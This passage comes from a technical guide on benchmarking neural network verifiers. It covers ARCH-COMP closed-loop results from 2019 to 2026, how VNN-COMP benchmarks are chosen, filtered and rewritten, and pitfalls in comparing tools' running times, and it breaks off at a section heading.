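The tools differ widely in how finely they split the initial set for the real pendulum. In 2025, NNV divided it into 35 × 40 = 1,400 regions and took 99 seconds. In 2026, JuliaReach, an open-source tool written in Julia, used 12 boxes and took 4.1 seconds. CROWN-Reach reported no split and took 0.6 seconds.

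### How the category developed

Of the three tools in the 2019 edition, only NNV returned the following year.

| Year | Tools | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig | 5 |
| 2020 | NNV, OVERT, ReachNN*, VenMAS | 7 |
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 |
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
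| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 |

The 2021 edition still had seven benchmarks. Citing editions by year is safer than citing them by number, because Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, and Sasaki and colleagues (2026) both call theirs the eighth.

*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) states that tools verified fewer than two benchmarks each on average in 2019. It says the tools "successfully verified" 60% of instances in 2021, 75% in 2022 and 78.3% in 2023. The 2023 figure matches 47 of 60 results, a total that seems to include falsified instances.

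Many of the tasks come from people who also develop tools. TORA and the unicycle are from the developers of Sherlock, and were still called Sherlock-Benchmark-9 and Sherlock-Benchmark-10 in 2023. Chelsea Sidrane, who was a developer of OVERT, and Amir Maleki contributed the two pendulums and the airplane in 2020. The cruise control follows an example from the software company MathWorks, with equations from a paper by NNV's developers. VerticalCAS originated with Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote *Reluplex*. The docking task adapts a set of aerospace environments for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

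The navigation task has two controllers for the same robot, a standard one trained on single points and a "robust" one trained on whole sets of states. CORA's developers devised the robust training method. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds. The difficulty of a closed-loop instance therefore depends on how the controller was trained as well as on its size.

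Participants choose the benchmarks in an open online forum. The organisers acknowledge that the choice involved compromises and may favour some tools. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) explain that they kept the 12 benchmarks of 2024 because some remained unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues give the same reason for 2026 and add that a stable set makes progress visible from year to year.

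Results from earlier editions are harder to compare because some definitions changed. In 2023, the single pendulum's starting angle could be as large as 1.2, and all three tools found a violation. With the current limit of 1.175, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify the benchmark. The allowed ranges for the double pendulum and the airplane have widened since 2023. The results would therefore seem contradictory to a reader who compared only the names in the tables.

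### The same benchmark name for different problems

Even within the 2026 edition, two entries for the same benchmark may concern different problems. The table below shows the main differences between the tools' results, excluding VerticalCAS.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | verified | verified | falsified | verified |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | verified | no entry | verified |
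| Attitude control | verified | verified | table: falsified; text: verified | verified |
| Quadrotor | verified | verified | no entry | unknown |
| Docking | unknown | no entry | no entry | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified | verified | no entry | no entry |
| CartPole | verified for a smaller initial set | unknown | no entry | no entry |

immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, supports only continuous feedback, in which the command changes at every instant along with the state. Its developers therefore ignored the control period in all six of their entries. For the single pendulum, they plot a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set that is still outside the safe range after 0.5 seconds. This disproves the property for continuous feedback but not for a torque that stays constant for 0.05 seconds at a time, so it does not contradict the other tools'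 proofs.

With the stand-in controller, starting from θ = 1.175 and ω = 0.2, the angle after 0.5 seconds is 0.971 with sample-and-hold and 0.983 with continuous feedback. For most of that time, the held torque is based on a slightly earlier state, when the pendulum leaned further and moved back more slowly, so the torque pushes harder towards upright. With a limit of 0.98, the two versions would get opposite verdicts from this starting point. The discrete-time version gives 0.994.

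immrax verified two of the TORA controllers in about 0.04 seconds each, while CORA took 2.4 and 4.7 seconds. However, immrax's proofs assume continuous feedback, which is a considerable change because these controllers issue a new command only every half second. The proofs therefore do not cover the controllers as the benchmark defines them.

For attitude control, the results table lists immrax's entry as falsified, but its developers write in the text that they verified the benchmark. The contradiction goes back to the 2025 report, where Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention counterexamples from immrax on both this benchmark and the single pendulum. The organisers' discussion in 2026 also treats attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome. However, immrax's developers show a reachable set for this benchmark and no simulation that violates the specification. The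 benchmark's definition may have added to the confusion, because the aim given at the end is to show that the specification "does not hold", although the other three tools prove that it does. Until someone reruns the published code, immrax's entry is not evidence for either verdict.

CORA's entry for CartPole has an asterisk because its developers shrank the initial set to 40% of its original width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the volume. CROWN-Reach's table lists a task called "Balancing" as unknown. This is presumably CartPole, which is otherwise missing from the table.

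JuliaReach's developers also proved two benchmarks for smaller initial sets, but listed the results for the full sets as unknown. For the quadrotor, the smaller set was 1% as wide as the original in each of six dimensions. For docking, they halved the range of both starting velocities, so the proof covers a quarter of the original volume. The times listed with the two unknown results, 9.5 and 7.5 seconds, match the times they report for the smaller sets.

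CORA thus received a tick for a proof covering 2.6% of one initial set, while JuliaReach received a question mark for a proof covering 25% of another. The question mark doesn't show JuliaReach's progress since 2023, when its docking proof covered only about four millionths of the initial set and its result was also "unknown".

### VerticalCAS and the pilot's choice

VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is initially descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

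An advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g = 32.2 feet per second squared. The property must hold for every permitted choice. With three options at each of ten steps, there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices.

If a tool cannot handle so many possibilities efficiently, the organisers allow it to use either of two fixed rules instead. One always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions, and JuliaReach ran only the middle-acceleration version.

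| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| 22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

The second row is easy to check by hand. Suppose the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the network calls for an upward correction from the first second, with the three accelerations above. With the middle acceleration, the aircraft are 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet apart after one, two and three seconds. With g/4, they are 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet apart, which breaks the rule.

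A violation under either fixed rule is also a violation of the original property, because the pilot is allowed to make those choices. A proof under a fixed rule is weaker. Even the "worst" rule picks the worst acceleration only for the current step, and a different choice might lead to a worse advisory later. The 2026 results therefore disprove the original property for three of the four descent rates and leave it open for 19.5 feet per second. JuliaReach's table includes only the middle acceleration, so it could give the impression that the system is safe at 22.5 feet per second.

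The written definition of VerticalCAS also contains errors. According to the text, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation falls by one each second, but in the printed equation it rises. The definition also gives the advisories' climb rates as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, which would be supersonic, so the unit is presumably feet per minute. A developer who used the printed unit would check whether the aircraft already complies with an advisory by comparing its climb rate with one 60 times too high.

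### Settings for each task

Most tools also use different settings for each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ on the single pendulum to 0.5 on docking, and its developers split the initial set by hand where necessary. CROWN-Reach's developers also choose splits for each task.

| Instance | JuliaReach | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, first controller | 240 boxes, 66 s | 12 boxes, 2.9 s |
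| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 72 boxes, 825 s | 225 boxes, 67 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | no split reported, 7.6 s | 25 boxes, 22 s |
| Quadrotor | not solved | 1,024 boxes, 3,466 s |

Splits and tolerances affect the running time but do not change the problem. If a tool is sound and its boxes cover the whole initial set, a proof that uses a split is as good as one without. The table does not include the hours a developer may have spent looking for settings that work. JuliaReach's tolerance on the unicycle was 10⁻¹⁵ in 2023 and 0.1 in 2026, so any difference between its times in those two years reflects the new settings as well as the new code.

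In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues described this manual tuning as the state of the art and noted that participants even wrote known counterexamples into their scripts. CORA had begun to automate the process by running random simulations first. If a simulation breaks the condition, CORA confirms the violation with a rigorous calculation. Otherwise, it attempts a proof. In 2026, its developers still adjusted its parameters for every benchmark. Such results show what a tool can do when an expert tunes it, and success on a new system may take similar effort.

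### Why the organisers do not rank the tools

The entries differ so much that a ranking would be hard to justify. In 2020, the organisers said they did not rank the tools because the problems were too diverse, there was no shared hardware and the competition was still young. All tools have run on the same machine since 2023, but there is still no ranking. Sasaki and colleagues write that they aim to show the range of existing tools, including work that a journal might reject for lack of novelty. This aim also explains why they accept entries that solve a modified problem. A strict rule would have excluded immrax entirely, although its results are informative as long as readers know about the continuous feedback.

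The 2023 report printed the fastest time for each benchmark in bold, which came close to ranking the tools. In its VerticalCAS column, the times for CORA and NNV were averages over all eight instances, while JuliaReach's was the time for falsifying two of them. The 2026 report instead has a separate table for each tool, which discourages such comparisons but leaves readers to find the differences themselves.

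Part of the problem is that closed-loop benchmarks have no equivalent of VNN-LIB. The controllers are available in ONNX, but the plant is typically a MATLAB function and the condition to be verified is written in plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file that would also record the control period and how the controller and plant are connected. With such a file, it would be clear that a tool that ignored the control period was not following the benchmark's definition.

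### Small networks and two unsolved tasks

The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. None has more than 12 inputs, and none has more than six outputs except VerticalCAS, which outputs nine advisory scores. The organisers call these networks "fairly simple" and point out that tools can analyse larger ones in isolation. The difficulty comes from running the network repeatedly, so these results are little evidence of how well a tool would handle a large image classifier.

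No tool has verified CartPole for its full initial set. The organisers attribute this to the short control period, which means the controller runs 500 times and the error can grow each time. The target is also tiny, since the cart's position, the angle and the angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero for the last two seconds.

Docking has been unsolved since at least 2023, even though its plant is linear and its controller has only two hidden layers. The organisers attribute this to the condition, a speed limit that involves squares and square roots and depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The initial set also leaves almost no margin. At its closest corner, the distance is 99 metres and the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second, while the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. JuliaReach halved the velocities, which reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198,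 below the limit at any distance.

### Checking whether two entries are comparable

The following checks are best done in this order, since a difference at an early step can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Find the definition for the year of each result, and compare the initial sets and the limits number by number.
2. Look for asterisks and for remarks in the text about smaller initial sets. If the text and the table disagree, run the published code or leave the entry out.
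3. Check whether each tool used sample-and-hold, continuous feedback or discrete time steps.
4. List everything that the controller does not determine, such as a pilot's choice or a disturbance. A proof has to cover every possibility, while a counterexample needs only one.
5. Compare running times only if the entries agree on all of the above, and report the number of boxes and whether the tool processed them in parallel.

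The unicycle entries show why the fourth step matters. CORA verified this benchmark in 8.0 seconds, JuliaReach in 7.1 and CROWN-Reach in 10.5, all for the same initial set and target. The benchmark includes a disturbance w of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach's developers model w as an unknown constant, so their proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the benchmark's ten seconds of motion. The effect is probably slight, but it could still matter because simulations reach the target only at the last moment. Sasaki and colleagues do not describe how the other two tools treat w, so a reader would have to check those tools' code before calling JuliaReach the fastest.

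## Choosing the instances of a larger suite

The participants in ARCH-COMP agree on a dozen control tasks in an online forum. VNN-COMP uses thousands of instances, so it divides the work of choosing them. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, the participating teams vote on them, and each proposer decides which networks, inputs and time limits to include. These choices strongly affect the results. In 2026, for example, nnenum solved all 62 instances of a benchmark on aircraft maintenance but only 22 of the 180 in the CORA benchmark.

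### Proposals and votes

For the 2026 edition, proposers submitted and discussed benchmarks from April to June, and the teams submitted their tools by mid-July. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Benchmarks with fewer votes went into the extended track, which has its own ranking, as long as they had at least one. Every proposal received a vote, so none was excluded.

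Ladner and colleagues list 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances and 6 extended ones with 245. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same voting rule, but that year had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. VGGNet16, ml4acopf and ReluSplitter moved from the extended track in 2025 to the regular track in 2026. A tool's regular-track totals for the two years therefore cover different problems.

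The voters have their own tools in the competition, so they have a reason to prefer benchmarks those tools can handle. They do not seem to vote purely on that basis, since the regular track includes the traffic-sign benchmark, where only three tools solved any instance, and VGGNet16, where only four did. Support for the file format may matter more. Four of the six extended benchmarks exist only in the new version of VNN-LIB, while every regular benchmark also has a version in the old format.

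The six-hour limit on each benchmark's total running time forces proposers to choose between many instances and long time limits. The sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP has 1,080 instances with 20 seconds each, while VGGNet16 has 18 instances with an average of 20 minutes each. A slow but powerful tool has a better chance on VGGNet16. The organisers do not seem to enforce the limit strictly, since their statistics list LinearizeNN at 15 hours and ml4acopf at 11.5.

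### Filtering by difficulty

A random sample of test images usually contains many instances that every tool solves immediately. Proposers often remove these to save computing time and make differences between the tools visible.

The α,β-CROWN team removed easy instances from its benchmark of vision transformers (ViTs), image classifiers that are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. The team first ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that starts from a point in the allowed region and moves it in small steps towards a violation, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts per image. It discarded every instance for which PGD found a counterexample and every instance that a simple CROWN-type method could prove. CROWN bounds the network's output with linear formulas and does no splitting. From the remaining instances, the team drew 100 at random for each of two networks.

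No tool found a counterexample in the ViT benchmark in 2026, as expected after such a filter. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Act was credited with proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, Act proved only 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so the ViT result needs an independent check before anyone cites it as progress.

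For CIFAR-100, the same team removed the instances that CROWN could prove but kept some violated ones, about 18% of the total, to help identify unsound results. The results of SuperSimple, the baseline that combines PGD with bounds but does no splitting, show how much difference the filters made.

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proven | SuperSimple: counterexamples | Most proven by any tool | Most counterexamples by any tool |
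|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 150 | 120 | 29 | 121 | 29 |
| CORA | 180 | 21 | 126 | 25 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 33 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 35 | 139 | 39 |
| Certified training | 60 | 0 | 11 | 27 | 11 |

On MalBeWare, the best possible tool could solve only one more instance than SuperSimple. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple proved nothing, so the number of proofs there reflects what a tool adds to simple bounds. SuperSimple did find all 33 counterexamples that any tool found, so the violated instances in CIFAR-100 are easy. Testing on them will reveal crude errors in a verifier, but perhaps not errors that occur only on hard instances. SoundnessBench, from the same team, contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find.

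Filtering out easy instances makes differences between tools look larger. Suppose a baseline solves 700 of 1,000 instances, tool A solves those and 200 more, and tool B solves those and 100 more. On the full set, A solves 90% and B 80%. After the proposer removes the 700 instances that the baseline solves, A solves 67% and B 33%. Both comparisons are correct, but a reader who wants to know how often a verifier succeeds on an ordinary image needs the results on the full set.

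### Sampling by running time

Konstantin Kaulen, the developer of SuperSimple, used a more detailed filter for his benchmark of certified-training networks, which are trained so that their robustness is easier to prove. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

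He then sorted the instances by running time and drew ten for each network.

| Running time of α,β-CROWN | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| timeout | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts thus make up 30% of the benchmark, six times their share in the original runs. To estimate how a tool would do on all the test images, a reader would have to weight its success rate in each group by that group's real share:

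estimated share solved = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄,

where w is a group's share of all test images for that network and p is the fraction of its sampled instances that the tool solved. Ladner and colleagues print the share of timeouts but not the other three. Even with all the shares, two or three instances per group would give only a rough estimate for any one network.

Choosing instances by one tool's running time also affects the comparison with other tools. If two equally good verifiers each fail on 5% of instances, but on different ones, a benchmark made entirely of one verifier's failures would score that verifier 0% and the other 100%. α,β-CROWN is at a similar but milder disadvantage on Kaulen's sample, because it had already failed on 18 of the 60 instances. It still solved 38 of the 60 in the competition, five more than second-placed Vibecheck, so its lead on the full set of images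 could be larger than the benchmark suggests.

Some proposers adjust the property instead of selecting instances. For the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, its proposers changed the size of the input region and the permitted violation according to how easily the PGD attack found a counterexample. The resulting limits partly reflect the strength of that attack, not only engineering requirements.

Counting the verdicts in the results is a useful check on a benchmark's description. In TLLVerifyBench, each property compares a network's single output with a random number. The number should be equally likely to fall inside or outside the range of outputs, and the direction of the inequality is random. A number inside the range always gives a violated property, and one outside does so half the time, so about three quarters of the instances should be violated, but in 2026 only 12 of the 32 were.

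### When developers supply the benchmarks

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, distinguish first-party benchmarks, which a verifier's developers create to evaluate their own tool, from third-party benchmarks, which are independent of any single verifier. They count ACAS Xu as first-party and criticise VNN-COMP for relying on benchmarks from verifier developers, which they say leaves the benchmarks insufficiently diverse and challenging.

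People with a tool in the 2026 competition proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them with collaborators at Northeastern University. The Stony Brook University group behind nnenum and Vibecheck proposed three, and developers of CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple proposed one each.

The α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks contain 1,006 instances, enough to compare them with the other 17 benchmarks. The table covers the four tools that solved the most instances in the regular track.

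| Tool | Solved of 1,006 in the α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks | Solved of 2,367 in the others |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 859 (85%) | 2,305 (97%) |
| Vibecheck | 828 (82%) | 2,280 (96%) |
| NeuralSAT | 548 (54%) | 2,089 (88%) |
| PyRAT | 541 (54%) | 2,138 (90%) |

The α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks are harder than the others for all four tools. α,β-CROWN leads PyRAT by 32 percentage points on them and by 7 on the others, and the pattern stays the same without safeNLP, which supplies almost half of the other instances. This is consistent with a bias towards the team's own tool, but Vibecheck, which a different group developed, comes within three points of α,β-CROWN on the same seven benchmarks. Like α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. The benchmarks may therefore favour this kind of method, or they may be difficult problems on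 which the two strongest tools have a larger lead. The totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

A filter based on CROWN can put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it removes instances that α,β-CROWN would solve within seconds, including any on which a rival would have failed. It can also favor α,β-CROWN because it leaves instances that need good splitting, which α,β-CROWN's developers have worked on for years.

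There are still good reasons to accept such benchmarks. Developers know which problems are just beyond current tools, while an outsider may propose networks that no tool can verify or that every tool can. Developers also propose types of network that they want the field to support, such as vision transformers and object detectors. Proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee winning on it, either. CORA's developers gave theirs an average limit of 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast verification, and CORA solved fewer instances than seven other tools.

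Researchers writing a paper can choose instances more freely than a team in the competition, since nobody votes on their choice and no rival tool has to run on them. If they use their own benchmark, they should add at least one from people who develop neither their tool nor its competitors. Collins Aerospace's benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components is an example, but seven tools solved all of it in 2026, so it can no longer distinguish the best tools.

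### Fitting an application to the format

Few applications consist of a single network with a box of inputs and a linear condition on the outputs. Proposers have to adapt the rest to this form, and their changes determine what readers can conclude about the original system from a result.

NN4Sys includes learned indexes, which are neural networks that predict where a record is stored in a database. The original design is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Most verifiers cannot handle this selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A property proved for the larger network may not hold for the tree.

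The power-grid benchmark keeps the original network, which predicts how to run a power grid at low cost. The verifier must check whether the predictions respect physical limits, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line. This check requires sines, cosines and squares, which the old VNN-LIB format could not express, so the proposers added layers that calculate the size of each violation. The property then only has to bound the final output. The result still applies to the original predictor, but tools that support only ReLU can no longer be used on the benchmark.

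| Benchmark | What the proposers changed | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys, learned index | one large network replaces a tree of networks | the replacement only |
| YOLO | a much smaller network replaces the main part of an object detector | the smaller detector only |
| LSNC-ReLU | a small ReLU network replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion | the approximate motion only |
| ml4acopf | added layers calculate violations of power-grid limits | the original predictor |
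| LinearizeNN | added layers compare the output with a linear formula of the inputs | the original network |
| MetaRoom | a separate range for each pixel replaces a small camera movement | proofs cover the movement, but a counterexample may be an impossible image |
| safeNLP | a box encloses the numerical encodings of altered sentences | proofs cover those sentences, but a counterexample may match no sentence |

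The last two rows need care because their input boxes can contain points that correspond to no real input. In MetaRoom, the camera moves along or turns about a single axis, so the real images form a curve among all possible images. The benchmark gives each of 5,376 pixel values its own range, so the box also contains many images that no camera position produces. In safeNLP, the best tools found 662 counterexamples among 1,080 instances, but a counterexample need not correspond to any sentence, so this figure does not give the share of sentences for which someone could fool the classifier.

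Even a change that preserves a network's function can affect which tool does well. TLLVerifyBench uses two-level lattice networks, which have several parallel computation paths that specialised algorithms can exploit. Its proposer stacked these paths into ordinary layers, with many weights equal to zero, because most tools accept only that form.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changed

A benchmark could once compare only the tools that could read its file format. *DNNV* (2021) describes a program that translates networks and properties into the form each verifier needs. This increased the number of existing benchmarks that the verifier Planet could run on from 5 to 16, out of 19. A table from that period may omit a tool because of its input format rather than the limits of its algorithm.

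The first version of VNN-LIB reduced this problem but had no precise grammar and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own reader, and the readers accepted slightly different files. The format also covered only one run of one network. Take the rule that a larger input must never produce a smaller output:

for all x and x′ with x ≤ x′, N(x) ≤ N(x′).

This involves two runs of N. In the old format, a proposer would have to build a network that contains two copies of N and calculates the difference between their outputs.

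Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, can express such a rule directly. It also has a formal grammar and supports nonlinear operations. Its developers supply standard readers for languages including C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. The organisers plan to move the competition fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

The wider range of properties initially means that fewer tools can be compared. All regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions, so a tool could use the old one if it did not support something in the new one. On each of the four benchmarks that existed only in version 2.0, between two and five tools solved any instances, so first place there is weaker evidence than first place among a dozen tools.

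### Generated instances

Benchmarks from applications differ in many ways at once. If a verifier succeeds on ACAS Xu and fails on TinyImageNet, the cause could be the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the type of layer or how the network was trained. A benchmark generator can vary these features systematically.

Xu, Shriver, Dwyer and Elbaum proposed such a generator, GDVB, in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (2020). It starts from one network and produces variants of different sizes and shapes. To limit the number of variants, it uses only some of the possible combinations of features. For example, three features with three settings each have 27 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair of settings from different features.

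Each variant is trained separately, so networks of different sizes also have different weights, and size may not be the only reason one is harder to verify. Li and Nguyen point out that retraining also takes a lot of computation, requires data that may not be available, and often produces instances whose correct answer is unknown.

Their tool ReluSplitter avoids retraining by rewriting a network without changing its function. They demonstrate it on a neuron that computes

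n = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1),

with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The sum lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active and a verifier never has to split on it. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and subtracts it from the sum to get t = x₁ + x₂ − 3.5. It then replaces the neuron with three others:

a = ReLU(t)

b = ReLU(−t)

m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

For any t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so m equals ReLU(t + 4.5), the original neuron. For example, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, t is −1.5, so a = 0, b = 1.5 and m = 3, as before. But t ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, so a and b can each be active or inactive, and the verifier now has two undecided neurons in place of one that was fixed.

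In Li and Nguyen's example network, the number of undecided neurons rises from two to four, and the number of combinations from 4 to 16. Only eight of these can occur, because a and b are never active together. A verifier that uses this connection needs one split to decide both neurons, while one that treats them as independent may need two.

The effect also depends on how the verifier computes bounds. Interval arithmetic puts a between 0 and 2.5 and b between 0 and 1.5, which still gives bounds of 3 and 7 for m, so it loses no precision at this neuron. Tools that propagate linear formulas lose more precision, because they had an exact formula for the original neuron and can only approximate a and b.

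A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so ReluSplitter has to use one offset for all outputs of a filter. It chooses the offset that makes the largest number of these outputs undecided.

Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on rewritten versions of four VNN-COMP benchmarks. On MNIST_FC, a benchmark of digit classifiers, the verifiers took on average more than five times as long as on the originals. On Oval21 and SRI_ResNet, some instances that had taken less than 120 seconds in their original form were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds.

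These slowdowns apply to the verifiers of 2025, and the strongest tools of 2026 did much better on the ReluSplitter benchmark. It has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, with the time limit tripled for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, NeuralSAT and Act 108 each, and PyRAT 94. Challenging the leading tools would require harder originals or more rewriting.

The rewritten instance has the same correct answer as the original, which helps only if the original's answer is known. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) criticises this dependence on known answers and notes that making neurons undecided changes only one source of difficulty. It proposes VeriStress-GT, a generator that has separate controls for different sources of difficulty and provides a mathematical proof of each instance's answer. The answers in SAT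 ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark, are also known in advance, because its proposer builds the networks from logic formulas.

Generated instances are best for finding out why a verifier slows down. They are poor evidence of how often it would succeed in practice, because engineers would not deliberately replace one neuron with three that do the same work.

### Do different tools solve different instances?

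If one verifier solved everything its rivals solved, the choice of instances would affect its lead but not its rank. König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn tested whether such a verifier existed in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024). They assembled 79 networks and compared CPU and GPU verifiers on local robustness. They ran existing software as a practitioner would, whereas teams in VNN-COMP adapt their tools to the benchmarks.

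They found no tool that was best on all instances. One of their measures of each tool's contribution was the Shapley value, which credits a tool for what it adds to different combinations of the others. When performance is measured by the number of instances solved, this divides the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solve it. A tool that solves few instances can still earn a useful amount of credit if no other tool solves them. They concluded that running a portfolio of verifiers could be more efficient than relying on one.

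The tools have changed since then, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other tool on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Vibecheck solved one more on TinyImageNet, and Act had a higher count on ViT, although its total of 200 is doubtful. These results do not refute the earlier study, because the competition allows tuning and two tools with the same total may have solved different instances.

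Combining tools can still help, especially on newer kinds of property. On the isomorphic variant of ACAS Xu, PyRAT proved 40 instances and found no counterexamples, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found four. Together they settled at least 44 of the 50. Totals alone don't show such differences, so a paper should also publish the result for each instance.

### A procedure for choosing a suite

The right instances depend on the claim. The 2026 results suggest the following choices.

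| Claim | Suitable instances | Unsuitable instances |
|---|---|---|
| Better splitting | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, certified training | MalBeWare, where SuperSimple solves 149 of 150 without splitting |
| Better bounds without splitting | an unfiltered sample of test images | ViT and CIFAR-100, whose proposers removed what simple bounds could prove |
| Better search for counterexamples | SoundnessBench and the traffic signs, where the tools differ widely | NN4Sys, VGGNet16 and YOLO, where no tool found any |
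| Support for new kinds of property | benchmarks that need VNN-LIB 2.0 | single-network robustness benchmarks |
| Success in a particular application | unselected inputs from that application | rewritten or randomly generated networks |

Suppose a team wants to claim that its new splitting rule proves more robustness properties of image classifiers within two minutes than existing rules do. It could proceed as follows.

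1. Write down the claim before running the new tool, including the type of network, the kind of property, the time limit and the tools for comparison.
2. Choose at least two benchmarks from different proposers, for example CIFAR-100 and certified training. Check how the proposers adapted the networks and whether the claim still applies to the originals.
3. Run a simple baseline such as SuperSimple on every candidate instance. Report how many it solves, and keep a random sample of these to show whether the new rule slows down easy cases.
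4. If the set is still too large, sample by difficulty using the running times of several existing tools. Leave the new tool out of this step, and publish the size of each group so that readers can weight the results.
5. Keep both violated instances and instances that hold, and state how many there are of each. Give instances with no known answer a separate count.
6. Add a generated set if the claim includes a cause. To show that the rule copes better with undecided neurons, compare original networks with versions that ReluSplitter has rewritten to different degrees.
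7. Publish the list of instances with the network files, the property files and the random seed, including the instances that the filter removed.

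## Comparing running times measured on different hardware

After choosing its instances, a team needs other tools' running times on them. Papers often report such times, but most were measured on the authors' own machines. So although Reluplex took hours on ACAS Xu and PyRAT took seconds, the difference does not show how much of the speedup came from better methods.

### Four ways to obtain a baseline

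The simplest option is to copy the published times and name the machines. This is defensible when the gap is far too large for hardware to explain, but it supports only a rough statement about speed. It also keeps the old time limit. Suppose a paper reports 40 instances that a tool failed to solve within 600 seconds. A machine 2.5 times as fast can do in 600 seconds what the old one did in 1,500, so the tool might solve some of the 40 on it. Copied failure counts can therefore make an older tool look weaker than it is.

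The second option is to rescale the published times. The team runs one old tool on its own machine, computes the ratio of the published time to the new one, and divides all the other published times by that ratio. This can produce larger errors than copying the published times, although it looks more careful.

Rerunning the old tools on one machine removes the hardware difference but takes more work. The main risk is using the wrong version or poor settings. α,β-CROWN's developers keep a separate repository for their 2026 competition entry and ask people to use the main version for anything except reproducing those results, so a paper that reports a time for "α,β-CROWN" should name the exact version. Comparing a rerun tool's results with its published ones before timing it can catch mistakes. If it solves fewer instances on a faster machine with the same time limit, the installation or settings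 are probably wrong.

The last option is to enter a competition, where the organisers run every tool and each tool's own developers choose its settings. However, VNN-COMP has one submission deadline a year and fixed benchmarks, so a team that needs results on other instances still has to rerun its rivals' tools.

SV-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify C and Java code, combines the last two options. Beyer and Strejček count 74 verification tools in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. Development teams actively supported 45 of them. The organisers ran the other 29, which had entered in earlier years, on the current tasks and machines but did not rank them. Developers of a new tool can therefore compare it with older ones without copying old running times.

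### A conversion factor that fails

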